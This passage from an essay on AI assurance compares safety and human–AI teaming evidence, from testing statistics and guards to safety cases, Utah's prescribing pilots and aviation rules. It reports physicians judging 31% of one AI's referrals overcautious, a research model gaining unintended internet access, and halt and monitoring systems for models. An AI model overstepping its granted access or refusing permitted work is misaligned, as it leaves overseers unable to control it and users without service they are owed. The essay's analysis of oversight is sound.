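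The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar list in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). A trustworthy system is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists the seven requirements that the European Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019: human oversight, safety and technical robustness, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fairness, benefit to society, and accountability. The international specification ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) instead defines trustworthiness in general terms, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

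These lists give teaming more prominence than dependability engineers do, because they include human oversight and explainability as separate items. But an umbrella term provides no way to choose between the properties it covers. Wing notes that a developer may have to give up some accuracy for fairness, and that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another. The ISO definition likewise provides no way to choose between people's expectations, and a vendor and a patient may expect different things from the same scan reader. Some properties are also harder to verify than others. Wing doubts that anyone can express transparency or ethics in the formal terms that a mathematical proof would need.

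Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) write in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that people will trust an autonomous system to act safely only if they can see that it does, so its designers must specify more than safety. That is a good reason to include teaming, although looking safe is an advantage only if the system is safe.

The fourth use, in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) by Huang, Kroening and colleagues, divides trustworthiness into certification before a system goes into use and explanation while people use it. This is fairly close to the line between safety and teaming, but the division by time is too strict. A hospital that buys a new scanner needs new evidence that the system is safe, even long after certification, and it should find out whether radiologists understand the system's explanations before any patient depends on them.

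| Use of "trustworthiness" | Place of safety | Place of teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Another word for dependability | one of five attributes | mostly left out |
| The means of making AI safe | the goal | useful if it prevents harm |
| An umbrella for a list | one item | several separate items |
| Certification and explanation | mainly a matter for certification | mainly a matter for explanation |

Practitioners may disagree less about what trustworthiness means than about how to establish it. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields from banking to defence. Their answers converged on defining a trustworthy system as one that does what it should, does it consistently, and does nothing else. Their approaches differed: some measured results in use, some relied on staged tests and quality checks, some accepted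 a known rate of error, and some restricted the AI so that it could do little damage. An architect of driver-assistance software, who was aiming for one failure in a hundred million hours, thought the methods did not yet exist: "We don't have trustworthiness at all, actually". The sample was small and chosen for variety, so it cannot show how common each approach is, but Bosch and colleagues found that one organisation often uses several.

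### The model or the system around it

Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the choice of method to a single question: how much should an argument for safety depend on the learned component? In what they call the *dependability perspective*, it should not depend on it at all. Engineers treat the model as a black box that might fail at any moment, and get their assurance from the parts around it. In the *trustworthiness perspective*, they try to assure the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in restrictions and automated examination. (The label is unfortunate, since dependability engineers use the same word for their own goal. Bloomfield and Rushby say they needed a name for the alternative.)

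Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour the dependability end of the spectrum. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they distinguish "safe AI" from "safe use of AI" and argue that people should stop pursuing the former by trying to align models. They consider aligning an opaque model intractable, but building a safe system around one merely difficult. They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence, and that nobody understands a learned model well enough to supply the remaining confidence.

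### How many tests it takes

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its scan reader makes a dangerous error on fewer than one scan in a million. If the true error rate is $p$ and errors are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ scans without one is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital needs a run of clean results so long that a reader with exactly that rate would manage it at most 5% of the time:

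$$(1-10^{-6})^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-10^{-6})} \approx 2{,}995{,}700$$

Showing that dangerous errors are rarer than one in a million takes about three million scans without a single one. Showing that the error rate is below $p$ takes roughly $3/p$ error-free scans, so a rate of one in a thousand takes 3,000 and one in a billion takes three billion. Even a perfect score on all 115,973 past mammograms in the British study of Google's system would show only that errors were rarer than about 1 in 39,000.

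One error during the test raises the number of scans required from 3 million to about 4.7 million. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed after a failure "astronomical", which seems too strong for a single failure. The greater difficulty is that a developer who finds an error will normally correct it, which produces a different model. The count then starts again unless someone can show that the correction changed nothing else.

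American roads have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider one death per billion miles a reasonable first target for self-driving cars. Showing by testing alone that the cars meet this target would require three billion miles of driving without a death. A thousand cars driving day and night at 30 miles an hour would need more than 11 years to cover that distance. The public may well demand a lower death rate. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that 320 deaths a year caused by driverless cars would still be a disaster, even though that is a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths.

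Even a long enough test can mislead unless the test cases are a random sample of the conditions of real use, someone judges each result correctly, and the future resembles the past. Three million scans from the old scanner would be poor evidence about the new one. Judging the results of breast scans is also slow, because a missed cancer may not come to light for years.

Engineers of conventional systems have the same problem with testing, and they solve it by adding what they know about the design. If they know nothing except that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ is only about 50%. Suppose instead that a thorough examination of the design has already made them 95% confident that it contains no faults that could cause a failure. Let $x$ be the chance that a faulty version would survive $n$ hours, failing at a constant rate. The chance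 that the system survives a further $n$ hours is then

$$\frac{0.95 + 0.05x^2}{0.95 + 0.05x}$$

which is at least 98.7%, whatever $x$ is. For a further $10n$ hours, $x^2$ becomes $x^{11}$ and the minimum is 96.4%. This is a simplified version of a method that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, called conservative Bayesian inference. Nearly all the confidence comes from the examination of the design, since the chance of survival would have been at least 95% with no testing at all.

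A developer can examine conventional software because people wrote it to do particular things for particular reasons. A learned model gets its behaviour from millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. If nobody can explain why it works, the developer can't justify the 95% and is left with the 50%.

This argument is strongest where failures must be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI need only modest confidence, for which statistically valid testing might be enough. A lender that could tolerate one bad decision in a thousand would need about 3,000 trials without a bad decision, which is manageable. They add that ordinary AI benchmarks do not qualify as such tests because their questions are not a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use.

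### Guards and what they can see

In the dependability perspective, engineers who cannot get enough confidence in a model rely on *guards*, separate components that check what the model does and step in when it breaks a rule. For example, a learned program might fly a drone that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. These guards keep the drone inside whatever the learned program does, and engineers can assure both of them by the usual methods.

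A hospital could guard a scan reader in a similar way, with a short conventional program that reads the scanner's make and software version from the image file and blocks any combination the hospital has not tested. This would have prevented the failure on the new scanner. Other tasks allow an even stronger guard, because a conventional program can check the whole answer. If a model writes a proof or a timetable, a checker can go through it step by step, regardless of how the model produced it.

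But no short program can check whether the reader missed a tumour, because it would have to find tumours in images, which is the task the hospital needed machine learning for. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this the central difficulty. A guard for a self-driving car can easily calculate whether a planned turn would hit a pedestrian, but only if it has the pedestrians' locations, and only machine learning can find those well enough. Engineers therefore have to choose between a crude guard that they can assure and one that uses machine learning, which may be good but is as hard to assure as the model it guards.

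Automatic emergency braking is one such cruder guard. Tests by the American Automobile Association found current versions somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side-on collisions at junctions. Crude guards also intervene when they don't need to. Suppose a car's main system correctly recognises an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system, which detects only an obstruction, slams on the brakes. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a separate learned system between the two that watches only for danger and would have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. Nobody could fully assure this middle layer, but it would not have to guarantee safety. It would only have to keep the emergency system's interventions rare enough to be tolerable, because frequent interventions give people a reason to switch that system off.

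A guard also needs a rule to enforce. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, under which overtaking drivers should return to the left promptly but without cutting in. People learn from an instructor what this means in traffic, but a programmer has to turn it into distances and speeds. For a general-purpose chatbot, the rule can depend on facts that are unavailable to the guard. For example, someone improving their English and someone disguising plagiarism could send identical requests to rewrite an essay.

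The most common guard for a model that reads scans is a radiologist. Bloomfield and Rushby include human review among their options, but warn that people typically either ignore an automated system or trust it completely. Teaming therefore matters much more to the dependability perspective than the engineers' list of attributes suggests. If the safety of the whole system depends on a radiologist catching the model's errors, the hospital has to show how often radiologists do catch them. In the British experiment, experienced readers using the tool caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading the same scans alone. An engineer who tested those readers only without the tool would have greatly overestimated how many of its errors they would catch.

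### Giving a model partial credit

Real designs fall between the two perspectives. Bloomfield and Rushby place them on a spectrum by how much "credit" the safety argument gives the learned component. In the Swedish screening trial MASAI, for example, a radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial never relied on the AI alone. But the AI selected which scans needed a second reader, which reduced the radiologists' workload. A hospital that gave the model no credit would keep two readers for every scan.

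Partial credit is attractive because it seems to reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose the hospital's target is still one dangerous error in a million scans. If the model gets no credit, the guard has to meet that target alone, which takes three million clean tests. If the hospital can credit the model with failing at most once in a thousand scans, a guard that misses at most one failure in a thousand appears to be enough, because a thousandth of a thousandth is a millionth. The model and the guard would then each need only 3,000 clean tests.

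The multiplication is valid only if the guard is no worse on the scans where the model fails than on any others, and it may be worse because some scans are hard for both. If the guard misses one in ten of the model's failures, the combined error rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the target. The hospital could check whether the guard catches 3,000 of the model's failures in a row, but at one failure per thousand scans, collecting them would take three million scans. All of the saving in testing therefore came from assuming that the failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby say more generally that no feasible test can establish independence at this level. They still recommend using varied components, which are usually more reliable together than alone, and object only to treating the multiplied failure rates as proof.

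People who work on the model itself hope to replace such assumptions with knowledge of how it works. In June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged progress in matching concepts to groups of artificial neurons, but thought it was still some way from what assurance needs. They also cited research that found that language models form significantly different concepts from people. An engineer who labels a group of neurons "tumour" could therefore be wrong about what those neurons respond to.

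This falls well short of how engineers can examine conventional software, but it means a model is not a complete black box. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might catch something the model registered but left out of its answer, which an outside guard could easily miss. It would help less if the model never registered the tumour, because there would be nothing to read. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, such a monitor could justify a little credit as one layer among several.

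Better training can be worthwhile even if the argument for safety does not rely on it. Bloomfield and Rushby call improving models by internal tuning "welcome and necessary", though insufficient. If better training halves a model's failure rate and the guard still catches the same share of failures, half as many errors reach patients, whether or not anyone can prove the exact rate.

Bloomfield and Rushby base some of their pessimism on the view that language models have no real model of the world. The case for guards does not depend on that view, because even a very capable model can fail in ways that nobody predicted, and its capability may lead users to watch it less closely. The dependability perspective is more convincing where the dangers are few and a conventional program can recognise them, as with the drone. If the task itself is perception or judgement, developers also have to work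 on the model, because any automatic guard will share its weaknesses.

### Whether acceptable risk is enough

The European Union tries to make AI trustworthy by regulating its risks. In a 2020 White Paper, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI, and proposed rules to create an "ecosystem of trust". The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) summarises the reasoning that regulating the risks should increase trust, which should increase use and eventually innovation. The AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, bans uses with unacceptable risks and requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before providers can sell them.

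In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) object that the Act treats trustworthiness as the same thing as acceptable risk. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU had adopted a "simplistic" idea of trust and was overselling what regulation could do. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), they warn that people's trust in AI may not match its trustworthiness. For example, citizens could distrust a system that passed every assessment or trust one that should have failed.

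One complaint is that lowering risk may not produce trust. This seems right, because trust depends on much besides a system's quality. A separate complaint is that acceptable risk is only part of what makes a system deserve trust. In Varshney's division, risk belongs to the safety half, and a system could cause very little harm even if its users misunderstood it or its purpose conflicted with theirs.

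The Act does more than limit risk. Ferrario and Hatherley describe how it turns the expert group's requirements into duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and instructions for the people who deploy them. In their view, these duties together form a notion of "correct functioning", which regulators use as a proxy for trustworthiness.

The proxy falls short when a system is updated. A provider needs a new assessment only after a substantial modification, one that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. Many smaller changes need no new assessment, but Ferrario and Hatherley point out that they can still alter how far users should rely on the system. The update in the earlier example, which made a model more accurate but its team less accurate, may well be such a change. Ferrario and Hatherley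 propose telling users about changes that pass a threshold of importance to them, because announcing every change would make the important ones easy to miss.

*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* gives a more favourable reading of the law. It describes the Act as assigning proxies for trustworthiness according to risk, backed by certification and human oversight. High-risk systems carry the CE mark to show that they conform to the Act. On this reading, a patient who cannot inspect a scan reader can instead rely on the provider that certified it and the regulator that oversees the certification.

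Engineers could add that the EU did not invent the idea of acceptable risk. Avižienis and colleagues judged whether a system is dependable by whether its failures are acceptable, and the international guide on safety standards that Zhao cites defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk. A regulator has to set a threshold, and "deserves trust" is too vague to enforce.

This is a good defence of acceptable risk as a condition for selling a product, but a weaker defence of the law's larger ambition. Article 1 of the enacted Act, which *Beyond Trustworthy AI* quotes, still aims to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". A radiologist can learn from a CE mark on a scan reader that the vendor has declared that the product meets the requirements, but not which of today's scans the model has probably got wrong.

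## How evidence for safety and teaming is gathered and judged

The CE mark on a scan reader rests on reasoning that the radiologist never sees. An assurance case writes out such reasoning so that others can check it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, such as "the reader misses fewer than one cancer in ten". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that bear on the claim. The argument is the rule that connects the two. If a hospital tries the reader on 2,000 old scans with known cancers and counts 150 misses, it has evidence. To support the claim, it must also argue that next year's scans will resemble the old ones.

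Engineers call a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument a *defeater*. An audit might show that the reader missed 30 of the first 100 cancers after installation, which contradicts the claim. The hospital might discover that the test counted some women as healthy when they had cancers nobody had yet found, which makes the evidence unreliable. Or the test results might be correct but come entirely from the old scanner, so the argument fails for patients scanned with the new one.

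Bloomfield and Rushby recommend recording such doubts in the case itself. The case's author can answer a doubt with more evidence, accept it openly as a remaining risk, or narrow the claim. For example, the hospital could limit its claim to the old scanner and rely on a guard to block images from any other scanner.

People who write safety cases usually want approval, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook doubts. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

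### A case for the scan reader

The top claim for the scan reader might be that it deserves the reliance this hospital's radiologists place on it when they screen the hospital's patients. That claim needs both a safety branch and a teaming branch.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The reader seldom misses a dangerous tumour on any scanner in use | Tests on scans from every scanner, with errors weighted by the harm they do | The tests include too few rare, fast-growing cancers |
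| Safety | It withholds its answer on unfamiliar scans | Tests on implants, new scanners and damaged images | Unfamiliar scans in practice look less obviously strange |
| Teaming | Radiologists overrule its wrong answers and accept its right ones | Trials with and without the reader, including cases where it errs | Radiologists were more alert because they knew it was a trial |
| Teaming | They go on doing so after months of use | Logs of each radiologist's own opinion, the reader's answer and the final decision | Radiologists look at the answer before recording an opinion |
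| Teaming | The reader serves the patients | An audit of its training labels and the vendor's fees | An update changes what the reader predicts |

Tests of abstention need to report how often the reader withholds its answer on unfamiliar scans and how often it does so on ordinary ones. Suppose the rates are 95% and 5%, and one scan in a hundred is unfamiliar. In 10,000 scans, the reader refers 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones to radiologists. More than four in five referrals are needless, and radiologists may start to ignore the warnings. Evidence that supports the safety branch can therefore raise doubt about the teaming branch.

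Monitoring reliance also requires checking which of the machine's answers people overrule, not just how many. Suppose the machine gives the right yes-or-no answer on 95% of scans, and two radiologists each accept 95% of its answers. One overrules all the wrong answers and no others, and so is right on every scan. The other overrules answers at random and is right on 90.5% of scans, which is worse than the machine alone. To tell them apart, the hospital must find out how the patients fared, then calculate what share of the wrong answers and what share of the right answers each radiologist overruled.

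Lee and colleagues explain why such a case is harder to keep valid for AI than for a bridge or a reactor. Developers discover many of a large model's capabilities only after training it. The owner of a system may not control updates to the model inside it, so the product can change after approval. Evaluators also often lack an agreed standard of correctness, so they show instead that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The Swedish screening trial supports a claim of this kind. Such comparisons are useful, but any faults in the baseline carry over into them.

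### York's method for the learned component

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York give a six-stage method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned model. Each stage produces a section of the written argument.

In stage one, engineers decide what the model must do for the whole system to be safe. They start from system safety requirements that other people have already worked out, including how much risk is acceptable. For a cancer-screening model, they would record which X-ray machines may supply the images, because performance can differ even between two configurations of the same machine. They would also record how closely an independent clinician will check the output.

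Stage two turns those needs into measurable requirements for the model. For example, a self-driving car may have to identify pedestrians near a crossing "in their correct position". Hawkins and colleagues translate this into a requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the person. For a screening model, they suggest setting required rates of true and false positives, taking into account what human experts achieve on the same task.

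In stage three, developers write down what the data must contain, then collect and check them. They keep separate sets for building the model, for their own testing and for final verification. In stage four they train the model and test it themselves. In stage five the model is verified on data that played no part in its development. In stage six they install the model in the larger system and test the two together. A bad result at any point can send the team back, perhaps to gather more scans or reconsider the requirement. The method generates considerable paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence.

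AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models that finish training before deployment. Its argument explicitly assumes that engineers gave the component the right requirements, which the safety case for the whole system must prove. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always bases safety requirements on the model's performance and robustness. In stage one, Hawkins and colleagues tell engineers to consider any human oversight, and problems such as automation bias, when deciding how strict the model's requirements should be.

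The requirement for the model therefore depends on an assumption about people. Suppose a hospital will accept 3% of cancers getting past both the model and the radiologist, and suppose radiologists never dismiss a cancer the model has found. If the engineers assume that radiologists catch 71% of the cancers the model misses, as British readers did when working alone, the model may miss up to 10.3% of cancers. If they assume 39%, the figure for the same readers using the tool, it may miss only 4.9%. If they choose 71% and the true figure is 39%, they could carry out stages two to five perfectly and still let 6.3% of cancers through, because each of those stages checks the model against the wrong requirement. Tests in stage six could reveal the mistake, but only if radiologists took part in them.

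York researchers have since widened the scope of these arguments. Zoe Porter and colleagues, including Ibrahim Habli, who also worked on AMLAS, designed a pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable. According to Lee and colleagues, the pattern makes principles such as fairness and transparency the top-level claims. The case can then address the system's purpose, which AMLAS alone does not. In 2025 Habli, Hawkins and others proposed the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"), which extends safety cases to whole systems built on general-purpose models. Stage one is much harder for these models because they don't have a single job, like reading scans, from which engineers can work out the hazards.

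### What two aviation regulators ask about people

Aviation authorities have decades of experience in judging machines together with their operators. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes a framework for trustworthy AI with four themes. AI assurance, which includes data management, closely matches Varshney's safety half. Explainability and human oversight belong to teaming. The last theme, ethics and societal acceptance, includes fairness and public confidence, so it overlaps with purpose but covers whom a system serves in less detail. EASA wants authorities to consider the themes together, not as separate checklists.

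EASA also sorts systems by how they share work with people. At Level 0, the AI processes information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, which includes human–AI teaming, it cooperates or collaborates with a person and takes some decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is advanced automation, where people may have little or no chance to intervene in real time.

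On the human side, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an applicant has dealt with alerts, explanations, training and the ability to override the system. It also suggests asking whether the person's role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations", and who remains responsible when the automation is advanced. EASA adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The question about abnormal operations is probably the most useful, because a role can be workable only while nothing goes wrong, as it was for Uber's operator in Tempe.

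The questions about the model are more exact. An applicant has to show how it verified the model's performance, robustness and ability to generalise to new data. These have established measures, unlike "realistic". But EASA offers these questions for early discussions, and its detailed rules may be stricter. NPA 2025-07, a proposal EASA published in November 2025, contains specifications for AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In June 2026 EASA also proposed a third issue of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper. Both were still proposals in September 2026.

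Under one of EASA's principles, less assurance would be needed where people rely on a tool less, and a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A radiologist who sees the tool's answer before looking at the scan has not checked it independently. An applicant who wants to provide less assurance should therefore have to show how often the checker notices a wrong output.

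The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is narrower, concentrating on safety. One of its guiding principles is to avoid personifying AI. The agency regards AI as a tool for which designers and operators remain responsible, and it has no counterpart to EASA's teaming level. Because the roadmap is a plan and not a set of certification rules, existing rules largely govern human factors. For airliners, an applicant must show that equipment behaves predictably and unambiguously for the crew, and that the crew can intervene and manage their own errors. Europe has a nearly identical rule.

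The two agencies therefore differ more in vocabulary than in what they want from a cockpit. Both approaches treat it as a problem if a pilot cannot predict what a learned system will do next. Shneiderman would prefer the American wording, and Wood probably the European. The European approach has the advantage of naming overtrust and undertrust as hazards of AI in particular, which makes it harder for an applicant to treat an old cockpit evaluation as sufficient.

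### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is gathering evidence about an AI system while patients use it. Since October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has prescribed acne treatments to adults there without an office visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review only a weekly sample. The system can prescribe only pre-approved topical treatments and does not handle severe acne. These limits are a form of inherently safe design, and they probably protect patients more than the reviews do.

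By the calculation for error-free tests in the previous section, 100 patients without a failure would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Five hundred patients without a failure would lower that limit to 0.6%, and one failure among the 500 would raise it to about 0.95%. A rate of 0.6% may be tolerable if a failure means an ineffective cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that could kill.

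These figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, they would disagree with it on 20 of the next 500 patients, so nobody should expect a run without failures if every disagreement counts as one. But most disagreements will do no harm, and some harms will follow prescriptions that everyone agreed on. For example, a review on the day of the prescription will miss a skin reaction that takes two weeks to appear.

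The reviewers can miss errors too. If they notice only a share $s$ of the bad prescriptions, then 500 reviews without a problem show that the failure rate is below

$$\frac{0.6\%}{s}$$

For reviewers who catch half, the limit is 1.2%. The pilot's safety evidence is therefore only as good as the evidence about how carefully physicians review a recommendation already on the screen.

The weekly samples will reveal changes slowly. Suppose physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and an update raises the rate of bad ones to 1 in 200. Even reviewers who never miss an error have less than a 10% chance of seeing one in any week. They would need 30 weeks of the year-long pilot to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

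Utah has some results from an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

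Across all cases, physicians would have wanted more information before about 6.5% of renewals, and judged about 8.7% to be needless referrals. The state's AI office welcomed the caution, which is reasonable for a new system. But the physicians judged the cases using information the AI had gathered. If it had failed to ask a patient about a new side effect, the physician might have had no reason to object. A stronger test would have a second clinician interview some patients from scratch.

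In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended because renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill, and called each such agreement "a controlled test". According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found it unclear how far Doctronic would be held responsible for injuries, and worried that vendors could significantly change a system after its approval without the same scrutiny.

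The contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses both points. It forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, and it requires all parties to sign any change to the approved plan. It also prohibits selling patients' data and makes the company label advertisements and disclose their sponsors. These clauses concern purpose because they limit how Nolla could profit at its patients' expense. The state grants relief from some of its licensing rules but expressly does not endorse the product.

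### Safety cases at an AI developer

Developers of the most capable AI models have also begun to borrow the safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acts against its developers' intentions.

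OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an incident in which a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before release. Under Tate's definition, however, assurance requires the justified confidence of the authorities who regulate a system's use, so a company's own review is not enough.

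At this stage the people who work with the model are mostly the company's own staff, so teaming evidence concerns whether they can supervise it. OpenAI reports that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is a specific claim that an outsider could test. But that figure leaves out the time staff take to notice a problem and agree that it is serious. If that took an hour, halving the 35 seconds would make almost no difference. A safety case for the halt system therefore needs drills that start without warning and are timed from when the model first misbehaves.

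### Whether the two kinds of evidence meet the same standard

In these examples, evidence about teaming generally has to meet a lower standard than safety evidence. AMLAS has a stage for verifying the model but none for verifying the radiologist's share of the work, which it takes as an input from the wider system. EASA asks that the model be robust and that the human's role be realistic. Utah moves from one stage to the next based on the number of patients, although the value of each review depends on the reviewer.

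There are some good reasons for the difference. A vendor controls its model but not the staff of every hospital that buys it. Staff also perform differently depending on their experience, tiredness and workload, so a result from one clinic may not hold at the next. But a model's accuracy may not carry over either, and engineers respond by testing the model at the new clinic while still requiring the vendor to provide an accuracy figure.

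Testing how well people catch a system's errors is sometimes much easier than testing the system itself. Suppose a hospital wants to be 95% confident that its radiologists catch at least 80% of the reader's errors. It can slip 60 errors into their work and check that they catch at least 54. This takes far fewer cases than the three million scans in the previous section's test of the reader, because 80% is a modest target and the hospital can create the errors instead of waiting for them.

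But the 60 errors must be rare, or the radiologists will become more watchful than they normally are. If one scan in a hundred contained an error, the test would need 6,000 scans, spread over many radiologists so that a single careful one does not decide the result. The hospital could use old scans with known cancers and invented names, so that no patient depended on the outcome. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

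Researchers cannot test a system's purpose by planting faults and counting how many a radiologist detects. But an auditor can find out what a model learned to predict, how its vendor earns money, and whether patients agreed to the use of their data. Like a financial audit, this kind of review can be strict without producing an error rate.

Utah could test its reviewers by mixing just fourteen fictitious patients with deliberately wrong prescriptions among the 500 in the second stage. If the physicians caught all fourteen errors, the state could be 95% confident that they catch at least 80% of such errors. If they missed several, the state would have a good reason not to move on to weekly samples, even if the reviews of real patients had found nothing wrong.
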